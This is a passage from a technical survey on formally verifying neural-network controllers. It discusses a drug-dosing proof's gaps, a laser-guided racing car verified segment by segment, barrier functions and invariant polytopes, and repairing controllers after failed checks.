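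### Vancomycin by mouth

The concentration formula assumes that the patient swallows the drug. But the Latvian study states that vancomycin should go directly into a vein for infections that have spread through the body, because the gut absorbs very little of it. *An elderly woman with 'Red Man Syndrome' in association with oral vancomycin* cites an experiment in which healthy volunteers took seven oral doses of 250 milligrams, eight hours apart, and had no detectable vancomycin in their blood. Doctors prescribe oral vancomycin mainly for bowel infections. In some patients with an inflamed bowel and severe kidney failure, however, the drug does reach the blood. One girl without kidneys had a blood concentration of 34 milligrams per litre after oral doses.

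The proof does not apply to intravenous treatment. An injection reaches the blood at once and raises the concentration by the full D/V instead of 0.774 · D/V. In the worked example, the bridge permits 646 milligrams at a concentration of 10. Injecting this dose all at once would raise the concentration to 22.9, and infusing it over an hour would raise the concentration to 21.3. Both are above the limit of 20, so a network that passes the check could give an overdose.

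The bridge for a drip is simpler:

D ≥ 0 ∧ c + D/V ≤ L.

The simpler bridge needs no exponentials, and its timing rule requires each infusion to end before the next decision. It also holds for every elimination rate, which is useful because the kidneys remove vancomycin and the drug can damage them. With the oral bridge, if a patient's elimination rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour and nobody updated the constants, the concentration after a first dose of 1,292 milligrams would peak at 22.1 instead of 20. The simpler bridge still assumes a single well-mixed volume. An injected drug takes time to spread from the blood into other tissues, so the early concentration can be higher than this model predicts. Sirman and colleagues mention that more accurate vancomycin models with several compartments exist.

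The constants in the exported Rocq file don't fit the drug either. The elimination rate is 3.5 and the interval between doses is 2, so elimination alone would halve the concentration in a tenth of the interval. With doses every 12 hours, that is a half-life of 1.2 hours. *Recent Advances in the Development of Semisynthetic Glycopeptide Antibiotics* gives 6 to 12 hours in healthy adults. The Rocq theorem holds for other rates too, but Marabou would have to check the network again with realistic ones.

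The proof also makes two assumptions about the network's inputs. First, it assumes the network receives the exact current concentration, with no measurement error or laboratory delay. Second, it assumes body temperature stays between 36.5 and 40 degrees and white blood cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre, because Marabou checked only those ranges. The simulator that produced the training data keeps both values within clinical limits, but a real patient can develop a fever of 41 degrees, which the proof does not cover.

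### Too little of the drug

Sirman and colleagues aimed only to show that a network could satisfy the bridge, and they did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. They trained it on data from 50 simulated patients over 24 days, with doses chosen by a fixed set of rules. The bridge sets no useful lower limit on the dose so, like the maze controller that never moves, a network that gave every patient a dose just above zero would pass all the checks.

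The choice of L also affects whether any network could treat the infection. In the worked example, if a network always gives the largest dose the bridge permits, the doses settle at about 800 milligrams and the concentration falls to 7.6 milligrams per litre before each new dose. This is below the Latvian study's threshold of 10 for adequate treatment. The study recommends monitoring the lowest concentration between doses, so a ceiling of 20 at every moment is much stricter than keeping that lowest value between 10 and 20. With a ceiling of 30, the same policy would keep the concentration above 11 once the doses had settled.

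## A robot car steered by laser scans: cutting the proof at other points

In the examples so far, the network's input is the state itself or, in the crosswind example, a measurement of it with a small, bounded error. Many robots have only indirect sensor data. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated F1/10 racing car that drives through corridors with a laser scanner (LiDAR). The scanner measures the distance to the nearest wall in 21 directions. The car's neural networks use these distances to set the steering angle, without access to the car's position, heading or speed, or to a map of the building.

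### The sensor as a third part of the formula

Write o for the sensor reading and Sense(s, o) for the formula that says which readings are possible in state s. One step of the loop is then

Sense(s, o) ∧ Net(o, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′).

In a corridor, Sense is a geometric calculation. A ray that meets a wall at angle φ from the perpendicular has length d/cos φ, where d is the car's distance from the wall. If the ray meets no wall within 5 metres, the reading is 5.

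Suppose the car drives along the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide. The ray pointing 11.5 degrees right of straight ahead reaches the wall after 3.76 metres. If the car turns one degree left, this reading rises to 4.12 metres, while the ray pointing almost directly sideways changes by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a small movement can also make a ray hit a different wall, so the formula needs several cases.

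A network verifier needs to know which readings to consider, and Sense may be too complicated to include in its query. A second intermediate condition, here called View, can separate the two:

- Inv(s) ∧ Sense(s, o) ⇒ View(s, o)
- View(s, o) ∧ Net(o, a) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)
- Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)

This is Hoare's rule applied to three statements in a row. View generally has to mention both the state and the reading, because the bridge predicate does.

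View also has to preserve some of the relationships between the readings. If the car is within 15 centimetres of the middle, each sideways ray reads roughly 0.6 to 0.9 metres. A View that only limited each reading to this range would allow both rays to read 0.6 at once, as if the corridor were 1.2 metres wide. The network might steer dangerously in response to this impossible scan, which would make the proof fail.

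View is unnecessary if a tool can handle the sensor and the network together. Ivanov and colleagues take this approach, keeping the sensor, network and physics in one model and dividing the route instead.

### Five kinds of corridor

Their routes consist of five kinds of segment: straight corridors, 90-degree turns to the left or right, and 120-degree turns to the left or right. Each kind has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, which contains the states in which it may leave. The proof has three requirements:

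- Every starting state is in a pre-region.
- From any state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall, and it doesn't leave the segment anywhere else.
- Any state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next, once its coordinates are measured from the start of that segment.

Safety follows by induction on the number of segments. The car enters the first segment in its pre-region, crosses it safely and leaves in its post-region. This puts the car in the pre-region of the second segment, so the same argument applies to that segment and each one after it.

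Segments can follow one another in any order, so the proof covers all 25 ordered pairs of segment kinds. This avoids a separate proof for each of the almost 10 million routes of ten segments. The layout therefore does not have to be known, as long as the building consists only of these segments. The argument also proves that the car makes progress, because it shows that the car always finishes the segment it is in.

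For the laser-guided car, all five kinds of segment have the same pre-region:

- between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall
- up to 0.24 metres past the start of the segment
- heading within about a quarter of a degree of the corridor's direction
- speed exactly 2.4 metres per second

The 0.24 metres allow for the distance the car can travel between the controller's decisions, which come only ten times a second. The speed is the car's top speed in the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover acceleration from rest.

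The post-region of the 90-degree right turn is an example of how the regions fit together. In the coordinates of the turn, x is between 8 and 8.24 and y is between 5.67 and 5.75. In the next segment, the distance from the start is x − 8 and the distance from the left wall is 6.5 − y, which gives exactly the position ranges of the pre-region.

An algorithm finds these boxes from simulated runs. It starts with small boxes and enlarges one whenever a run that should end inside it ends outside. If a box would have to include a state from which the car crashes, the algorithm stops. The finished boxes are consistent with the simulated runs, but the verifier still has to prove that they work for every state.

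### Choosing the right controller

The car has two steering networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons. One handles 90-degree turns and straight corridors, and the other handles 120-degree turns. For left turns, the software mirrors the scan and reverses the steering. Six smaller networks use the scan to classify the kind of segment the car is in.

These decisions can be wrong. From the entrance to a sharp turn, the corner may be more than 5 metres away, so the scan looks like one from a straight corridor. The proof covers the car's motion under whichever steering network the smaller networks select, even when they select the wrong one.

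Unlike the controllers in the earlier examples, this one has a memory, because each decision can depend on the previous one. The pre-region specifies only position, heading and speed, so a complete proof must also cover every decision that could be in memory at the start of each segment.

### Straight corridors of any length

Turns have a fixed length, but a straight corridor can be arbitrarily long, so its proof needs a second induction. A one-step invariant is hard to find here because a car that is at the right edge of a candidate region and facing slightly right leaves the region as soon as it moves, even if the network soon steers it back.

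Ivanov and colleagues instead use a recurrent set, to which the car returns after a fixed number of steps. They prove that the car reaches this set after entering the corridor, and that from any state in the set it returns to the set further along the corridor, staying within the position and heading limits of the post-region on the way. In a straight corridor, the laser readings don't depend on how far the car has driven, so a single check covers every repetition.

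### What the proof cost

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a reachability tool for networks with smooth activation functions. To limit its overestimation, they divided each turn's pre-region into 1,000 pieces, 5 millimetres on a side, and verified each separately. The table gives averages per piece. A branch is a separate case the tool must follow, for example because a ray might hit either of two walls.

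| Segment | Pieces | Branches | Total hours | Hours on the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.58 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 0.53 |
| Straight, after entry | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeated part | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The verification succeeded, but it took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on their 80-core machine with every core busy. Some pieces had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

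The networks account for about 5 percent of the verification time. Most of the rest goes into the sensor geometry and the car's motion. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the car whose controller reads the exact state. Verifying its two right turns took under 4 hours in total, compared with about 18,000 hours for the laser version. The sensor explains only part of this difference, because the simpler version also had smaller networks, with 16 neurons per layer.

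The delay between decisions also makes the proof take longer. If the controller could switch at the exact moment the car enters a new segment, each turn would need only 20 pieces, and verifying all four turns would take about 200 hours.

These results date from 2021. The scan is much coarser than a real one, which has 1,081 rays. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues had found in *Case Study* (2019) that Verisig could handle only about 40 rays, even for a single turn. Later work on the same car focuses on sensor errors. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) keeps the 21 rays and adds random noise to each, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models rays that reflect off shiny surfaces.

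Other researchers have applied this kind of composition to more general tasks, such as visiting several places in a given order. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) combines already trained networks for systems with linear dynamics. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) allows bounded noise. For each stage of a task, its method checks that at least one available network brings the system to the next region within a finite number of steps and keeps it in the permitted area until then.

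### Between segments or inside a step

Both ways of dividing the proof are forms of assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule: the whole system is safe if one component is safe under an assumption that another component guarantees. The main difficulty is finding a suitable assumption.

A bridge links state and action within one step and separates the network from the physics. A pre-region contains only states and applies only when the car enters a segment. It keeps the network and physics together, but a reachability tool has to follow them through only one segment at a time. Overestimation builds up only within that segment, because the next calculation starts afresh from a pre-region. Dividing the proof this way also makes it unnecessary to know the layout.

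The conditions between segments can be simpler than an inductive invariant. An invariant that holds at every step has to include all the states the car passes through during a turn, which form a curved tube. A pre-region can be a small box at the entrance to a segment, because the reachability tool computes the states in between.

Ivanov and colleagues criticise methods that reduce safety to a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. They argue that finding this condition is essentially as hard as finding a loop invariant. Two years later, Zhou and Tripakis automated the search for the bridge, but they still take the invariant as given, so part of the criticism still applies. A proof could combine the two approaches by using a bridge for the steps inside each segment.

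### Between layers of the network

A network can also be too large to verify in one piece, because a verifier that runs on a graphics processor may run out of memory before it finishes. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CoVeNN, a program that divides a network between layers and verifies the parts one after another. The intermediate condition gives a range for each neuron value passed from one part to the next.

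In their example, the first part passes two values, n₁ and n₂, to the second. CoVeNN looks for ranges that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to prove the final property:

1. An existing verifier bounds n₁ between −5 and 5 and n₂ between −10 and 10. These ranges are correct but too wide for the second part of the proof.
2. CoVeNN samples the first part's outputs and finds values from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. Other inputs may produce values outside these ranges.
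3. It tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, but the verifier can't prove them.
4. The failed attempt still yields proven bounds, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. With these, the second part of the proof succeeds.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 problems about networks that classify or reconstruct images, using a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of them, while the verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved 14 and 11 on their own. Without the refinement in steps 2 to 4, it proved 45. For the largest network, which had 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties and the other two verifiers proved none. When CoVeNN can't prove a property, it returns "unknown", because it doesn't search for counterexamples.

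None of these tests involved a control loop. CoVeNN checks properties of the form "inputs in this region give outputs in that one". A state-action bridge also relates each output to the input that produced it, and the ranges at the cut don't preserve that relation. One could split the states into boxes, as in the maze, and run CoVeNN on each box, but a camera image has far too many pixels to split the image itself into boxes.

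### Perception error as uncertainty about the state

Lin and colleagues assume that the perception network estimates the state with an error e of bounded size, so they avoid verifying the network itself. They look for the worst error at every moment. In the terms used above, View is the condition that the estimate lies within the error bounds of the true state.

One example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A deep network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a one-line formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Once error bounds replace the perception network, the remaining proof contains no neural network and applies to any perception network whose errors stay within the bounds.

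Lin and colleagues took the bounds from errors on simulated test images. Starting on the centre line, the aircraft is safe for 20 seconds if the bounds cover up to 99.68 percent of those errors. With bounds that cover 99.7 percent, the worst-case errors can steer it off the runway.

The 99.68 percent figure applies to individual errors and isn't the probability of a safe run. If the aircraft took ten images a second and their errors were independent, all 200 errors in 20 seconds would fall within the bounds only about 53 percent of the time. An error outside the bounds doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but it means the proof no longer applies.

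### When the sensor model is wrong

The corridor proof assumes that every laser reading equals the geometric distance to a wall. This can fail on a reflective surface, because the beam bounces away and the scanner registers open space. In their 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues tested twelve networks, each with 21 rays, on a real car. They had verified seven of them for a 7-second drive around one right turn.

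The twelve networks completed 109 of 120 runs without hitting a wall when most reflective surfaces were covered, and 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. In the uncovered runs, five of the seven verified networks were each safe in nine runs out of ten, but the other two were safe in none and two. Three networks without a finished proof had eight or nine safe runs each.

The proofs held for the model, but the real readings violated their assumption. The obvious remedy is to include missing rays in Sense. If any five or fewer of the 21 rays could fail, each scan would have 27,896 possible patterns of failure, and the pattern could change at every step. The controller would also have to be safe under all of them. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but they could not train a network that handled such faults.

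Cameras are even harder to model, because no short formula gives the image for each state. A sensor model can be learned from data, but a proof then covers only the images or scans that the model can produce. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* uses a classifier to model the laser's faults. Even if a controller is proved safe with such a classifier, glass doors in a new building may cause faults that the classifier doesn't predict.

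## Invariant sets found by learning: barrier functions and polytopes

In most of the proofs so far, a person supplied the candidate invariant. For the maze it was a rectangle, and for cruise control it followed from a formula for braking distance. For most trained controllers, nobody knows such a set in advance, and neither a bridge nor an undivided check can prove inductiveness without one.

### Why a candidate is hard to find

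A loop is safe exactly when it has an inductive invariant, so a program that could decide whether any given system has one could also decide whether that system is safe. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and others that safety is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. No search for invariants can therefore settle every such system, though a search can still succeed on many particular systems.

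The heated room example shows how a candidate can fail. The room starts between 20.2 and 20.4 degrees, and from any temperature s between 20 and 21 degrees, its next temperature is 32.5 − 0.6s.

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| 20.25 to 20.35 | inductive, but omits some starting temperatures |
| 20 to 20.45 | not inductive, because 20 leads to 20.5 |
| 20 to 20.8 | inductive, and contains every starting temperature |
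| 20 to 20.9 | not inductive, because 20.9 leads to 19.96 |

If a set is too large, one can remove the states that escape and check again, but this process may never end because each removal can make the states that lead to the removed ones escape too. Suppose the search begins with all temperatures of at least 20 degrees. The first round removes temperatures from about 20.83 to 21.11, since the next reading after any of them is below 20. Above 21 degrees the heater is off and the next temperature is 0.9s + 1, where s is the current temperature, so temperatures from about 22.04 to 22.35 lead into the removed band. The second round removes those, the third removes a band above 23 degrees, and the process continues forever.

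In this example, we can stop after the first round and keep only the interval from 20 to 20.83, which is inductive on its own. The right piece is usually harder to identify when the system has several state variables and a trained network.

### A neural network as a barrier function

Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe the candidate with a second neural network, B. It takes a state and outputs one number, and the candidate is the set where B(s) ≤ 0. B is a barrier function if, for some constant γ ≥ 0,

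B(s′) ≤ γB(s) whenever B(s) ≤ 0.

If B(s) ≤ 0, then γB(s) ≤ 0 and therefore B(s′) ≤ 0, so the system cannot leave the set. With γ = 0, the condition is just B(s′) ≤ 0, which is ordinary inductiveness. A larger γ makes the condition stricter by limiting how quickly a run may approach the edge of the set.

For the heated room, two neurons are enough:

B(s) = ReLU(s − 20.3) + ReLU(20.3 − s) − 0.2.

This function is at most zero from 20.1 to 20.5 degrees. The loop maps that interval into the range from 20.2 to 20.44, so B is a barrier function.

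Training adjusts B at sampled states, with no guarantee for the states between them. The trained B may violate the condition at some states, and the set where B is at most zero may include unsafe states or consist of several separate pieces. Separate pieces are a problem because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump from one to another.

The heated room has such pieces if B is at most zero from 20 to 20.83 degrees and from 21.12 to 22.03. The two intervals together are invariant, but the upper one alone is not, because a room at 22 degrees is at 20.8 by the next reading. Certifying only the upper interval would therefore be wrong, even though B stays at most zero throughout the run.

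### Extracting a set that is really invariant

Vaisi and colleagues therefore look for a single piece that passes three checks.

1. They join the controller, a network model of the physics and B into one large network that computes B(s′) from s. CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, bounds its output on boxes of states. The algorithm keeps a box if the upper bound is at most zero and splits undecided boxes down to a minimum size.
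2. Starting from a state where B is negative, a second algorithm traces the whole connected piece around it and checks that the piece lies inside the kept boxes.
3. The same algorithm then checks that B is positive everywhere outside the piece that a single step could reach, which rules out jumps to another piece.

The tracing works because B has only one hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two state variables, these boundaries are lines that divide the plane into regions. B is linear inside each region, so its zero line is straight there. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses into a neighbour only where B is negative on the shared boundary. A small linear program checks this for each boundary.

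N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, or 211 for 20 neurons. Going from 32 to 64 neurons raises the maximum from 529 to 2,081, and the median time in the paper's timing experiments also grew about fourfold. The maximum also rises with the number of state variables. With six of them, 64 neurons allow up to 83 million regions.

### A pendulum and a bicycle

Vaisi and colleagues applied this to keeping an inverted pendulum upright and to balancing a bicycle. In both cases they trained the controller and B together. The times are for a 2020 laptop.

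| | Pendulum | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons in the controller | 5 | 5 |
| Neurons in B | 20 | 10 |
| First check | 1.2 s, 25 boxes | 9.5 s, 125 boxes |
| Second and third checks | 8.3 s | 8.8 s |

For both systems, the algorithm found an invariant set inside the safe region. However, the proofs apply to a network model of the physics, which Vaisi and colleagues fitted to 2,000 random samples of the real equations. The researchers do not bound the difference between the model and those equations.

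The fitted network may differ substantially from the real pendulum. The third check needs a factor L such that one step makes the distance between any two states at most L times as large, and Vaisi and colleagues use an estimate of 0.8. In the real equations, the next angle is the old angle plus 0.01 times the velocity. Two states that differ only in angle are therefore at least as far apart after the step as before it, so L must be at least 1. Either the estimate is too low or the fitted network doesn't behave like a pendulum. A low estimate would do little harm, because the formula that uses it has enough slack for any L up to 1.8. But if the network fits poorly, the certified set may not be invariant for the real pendulum.

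The bicycle model has a clearer problem, because it contains the tangent of the handlebar angle. The tangent is unbounded near 1.57 radians, and the safe region extends to 2 radians, so no ReLU network can match the equations near 1.57. The region also allows the bicycle to tilt by 2 radians, or 115 degrees, which is past lying flat on the road.

This method has no intermediate condition between controller and physics, because the first check bounds everything in one network. But its candidates would suit a split check well, which would remove the need for a fitted model. A network verifier would bound the pendulum controller's five neurons. The environment condition would contain the real pendulum equation and the 20 neurons of B, a small problem for a solver that accepts sines, such as dReal.

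### A polytope instead of a box

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) let the user choose the set, then train a controller to make it invariant. The set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, defined by lower and upper limits on several weighted sums of the state variables.

Boxes are not general enough, as a simple mechanical system shows. Let x₁ be a position and x₂ a velocity, and let the controller choose the force u:

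dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u.

The box in which both variables lie between −1 and 1 cannot be made invariant by any controller. At the corner where both equal 1, the position is already at its limit and still increasing, so the system leaves the box whatever the force is.

Adding the condition −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the remaining polytope is invariant. To prove this, one checks that the system never moves outwards through any face. Checking three faces is enough, because the other three are their mirror images.

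| Face | States on it | Rate at which the limited quantity changes |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ between −1 and 0 | x₂, at most 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | x₁ between −1 and 0 | −2x₁ − 3, at most −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | both between 0 and 1 | −2(x₁ + x₂), exactly −2 |

None of the rates is positive, so no run can cross these faces. The sign condition requires the rate to be at most zero at every upper limit and at least zero at every lower limit.

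### The sign condition with a network in the loop

When the controller is a neural network, the largest rate on a face can't be determined by inspection, so Harapanahalli and Coogan bound it. They use CROWN to compute two linear functions of the state that enclose the network's output. Interval analysis gives similar bounds on the system's dynamics in terms of the state, the action and any disturbance. Substituting the first set of bounds into the second gives a bound on the rate for each face. If all of these bounds have the right sign, the polytope is invariant under all permitted disturbances.

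Interval methods can be applied to a polytope by treating each limited quantity as a separate coordinate. In the mechanical example, the coordinates are y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁ + x₂, and the polytope becomes a cube. Real states occupy only the part of the cube where y₃ = y₁ + y₂. On the face y₁ = 1, this constraint gives y₂ = y₃ − 1, which is at most 0 because y₃ is at most 1. A calculation that ignored the constraint would have to allow y₂ = 1 on this face, and the check would fail.

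The bounds still lose some precision. For the three faces in the table, the method guarantees rates of at most 0, −1 and −4/3, while the true maximum on the third is −2. Part of the loss depends on the conversion from the new coordinates back to the old ones. For example, the position can be computed as y₁ or as y₃ − y₂. These are equal for actual states but give different interval bounds, so training also chooses the conversion.

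The training objective adds a penalty to whatever error the controller is supposed to reduce:

λ times the sum over all faces of ReLU(r + ε).

Here r is the bound on the outward rate through a face, ε is a small safety margin and λ is a weight. The penalty is zero once every face satisfies the condition with that margin, and training can then mainly improve the controller's performance on its task. The proof uses the same r, so checking the set after each training step takes almost no extra computation.

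The linear bounds on the network's output form a state-action bridge, although Harapanahalli and Coogan don't use the term. The bounds contain no neurons, and the rest of the calculation uses only these bounds and the physics. The single-query check of the maze produced the same kind of bridge, a sloping band of permitted actions. This method has one band for each face of the polytope, and the bands have to hold only on the faces, because a continuous run can't leave the polytope without crossing a face.

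### From a segway to 28 vehicles

The first test was a segway with three state variables, in which each of eleven physical constants could be off by 2 percent. Training took 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of set-up. FI-ODE, an earlier method that certifies a set by checking many sample points on its boundary, took 2,758 seconds. But FI-ODE's invariant set had about a hundred times the volume, or almost five times the width in each direction on average. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because FI-ODE can shape it during training, whereas their polytope is fixed.

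The second test was a line of vehicles, each with a position, a velocity and an acceleration that a disturbance could change by up to 10 percent. For each vehicle, the polytope limits the position, the velocity and their sum, as in the mechanical example.

| Vehicles | State variables | Faces | Set-up | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 16 | 32 | 96 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 28 | 56 | 168 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

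The largest system has 56 state variables and took about 25 minutes in total. On a system that size, the algorithm that split the maze into boxes would create 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, pieces in its first split. The sign condition needs only one bound for each of the 168 faces and no splitting. The drawback is that if the bounds are too loose, the method cannot tighten them by cutting a face into smaller parts. It can only continue training or try another polytope.

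The network's task is easier than the size of the system suggests, because all 28 vehicles share one small controller. It has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and reads only six numbers about the vehicle and its neighbours. Harapanahalli and Coogan also trained it purely to satisfy the sign condition. As with the Van der Pol oscillator, the proof covers only a network that reacts continuously.

A trained polytope could be passed to a split check, since it consists of linear inequalities, which an SMT solver handles easily. If the controller acts at intervals, the environment condition would need a formula for the next state instead of the rates. Dividing the polytope into boxes would be practical for the segway but not for the vehicles.

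### Changing the coordinates and keeping the controller

Song and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check controllers that they cannot change. Their candidate set is always a box, and they train their invertible network, which changes the coordinates, until runs that start in the box appear to stay there.

To judge this during training, they simulate three steps from thousands of points in the box and penalise any step that ends outside a slightly smaller box. Some points are random, some lie on the boundary, and others come from a search for the worst violations or from earlier failures. α,β-CROWN checks every point in the box only after training. If it can't prove the claim, the method returns "failure".

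The method found invariant sets of very different sizes for the 45 test controllers. Experts had specified a preferred set for each system.

| System | State variables | Controllers | Volume found | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 0.03 to 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 51.2 |

The aircraft's sets have at most 0.025 percent of the preferred volume, although their ranges in most individual variables are similar to the preferred ones. The smallest box around such a set, calculated from the median ranges, has a volume of about 4.2. The set fills roughly 0.3 percent of that box, so it must be very thin or strongly curved. An aircraft whose position, speed and tilt are each within range would usually be outside the set, and the proof would not apply to it. The method doesn't let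 the user specify starting states that the set must contain, so it can return a valid invariant that is too small to be useful.

For comparison, Song and colleagues tried an existing method with its controller held fixed, and it found no invariant for any of the 45. That method normally adjusts the controller and the set together, but in this test it could adjust only the set.

This method doesn't use a bridge, and splitting the check with one would help less than usual. A bridge would still separate the controller from the physics, but the environment condition would include Inv(s′), which depends on the invertible network because that network determines whether a state belongs to the candidate. An SMT solver would therefore have to handle a neural network on the physics side too.

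### Sets that some controller could maintain

Each set so far is invariant under one particular controller. The condition for a controlled invariant set is weaker. Every state in the set must have at least one permitted action that keeps the system in the set. This action may differ from state to state, and the condition doesn't require any existing controller to choose it.

In the heated room example, the set of all temperatures of at least 20 degrees is controlled invariant but not invariant under the thermostat. With the thermostat, a room at 21 cools to 19.9, although a heater power of 7 percent would have been enough to keep it at 20. Full power keeps the room at 20 or above from every state in the set.

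Any set that is invariant under a controller with permitted actions is also controlled invariant. The maximal controlled invariant set, which is the union of all controlled invariant sets within the allowed states, therefore contains every candidate that could succeed, whatever the controller. If a starting state lies outside it, no controller can keep the system within the allowed states from there, so the search cannot succeed.

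*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) encloses this set from inside and outside. In the systems it studies, the neural network is part of the physics model, where it corrects the errors of a simpler formula, and there is no fixed controller. The method divides the allowed states into three groups of boxes: those that together form a controlled invariant set, those outside the maximal set, and those that remain undecided.

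The method tests a box by searching for one action that takes every state in it back into the set. There are infinitely many actions, but bounds on the next state that are linear in the action leave only a few to test. For example, suppose the room's box runs from 20 to 20.5 degrees and the temperature must return to the range from 20 to 22. With heater power a, the lowest next temperature is 19 + 1.5a, which is at least 20 when a is at least 0.67. The highest is 19.45 + 1.5a, which stays below 22 for every possible power. The result therefore changes only at 0.67, so it is enough to test one power below it and one above it. With several control inputs, planes instead of points divide the possible actions into regions, and each region needs only one test.

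A controlled invariant set is a natural starting point for a split check. The actions that lead from each state back into the set form its weakest bridge, which is also a control envelope and which Ye and colleagues call the regulation map. One could derive this bridge from their inner set, then use a network verifier to check whether a particular controller always outputs an action the bridge allows, as in the cruise-control proof. If the controller fails the check, a smaller set may still be invariant under that controller.

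### Repairing the controller after a failed check

When no candidate works, the controller may be at fault. Teuber and colleagues retrained their cruise-control network on the regions where it failed, but retraining changes the network everywhere and can introduce new errors. Kresse and colleagues instead change individual decisions with a procedure called ReachECO.

The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. Kresse and colleagues use a type whose training produces a digital circuit, so a repair is a small addition to the circuit that leaves the other cells unchanged.

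The difficulty is that the wrong decision may come well before the accident. In the cruise-control example, a car that braked too weakly could find at its next decision that even full braking was too late. The repair therefore works backwards from the failure:

1. Reachability analysis follows boxes of states forward until one of them can lead to an unsafe state.
2. The procedure looks for another action in that box that avoids the danger.
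3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier action, which must now keep the system safe for one step more. It can also record states from which every action fails, so that later searches avoid them.
4. A constraint solver combines the repairs, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell. The analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

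If the analysis finds an inductive invariant, it proves the repaired controller safe for all time. The procedure always ends, but it may return "unknown".

On the cruise-control problem, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and proved all of them safe for all time. The proofs apply to about 96 percent of the starting states in which the gap is below 100, the car is closing on the one ahead, and a crash can still be avoided. Repair and verification took 19 seconds on average when the procedure was given only the requirement that the cars must not touch, with full braking as the only alternative action, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

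With the same knowledge of unavoidable crashes, retraining a ReLU network and checking it with N³V took about half an hour and changed 48 percent of the network's actions, compared with 8 percent for ReachECO. Some of the difference in time comes from the type of controller. A controller with one action per cell needs no bounds on its output, so its half of the problem takes almost no computation.

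In the other two tests, small repairs were enough. A simulated car had completed 1,000 runs without entering an unsafe state, but the reachability analysis could not certify it until 39 cells were changed, which took 42 seconds. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, because the analysis overestimates the reachable states. In a version of the spacecraft docking problem from the ARCH competition, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. The docking proof covers the approach up to the moment of docking, and it applies to controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained, not to the competition's own network.

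ReachECO already handles the controller and the physics separately. A list that pairs each cell with its action describes the controller completely, so the list is a state-action bridge with no overestimation, and the motion analysis uses only these pairs. When the procedure ends with an inductive invariant, that invariant is a finite collection of boxes, which another program could recheck using the same list as the bridge. An ordinary ReLU network has no such list because its action can vary continuously from state to state, so it would have to be replaced with a controller that uses cells before it could be repaired this way.
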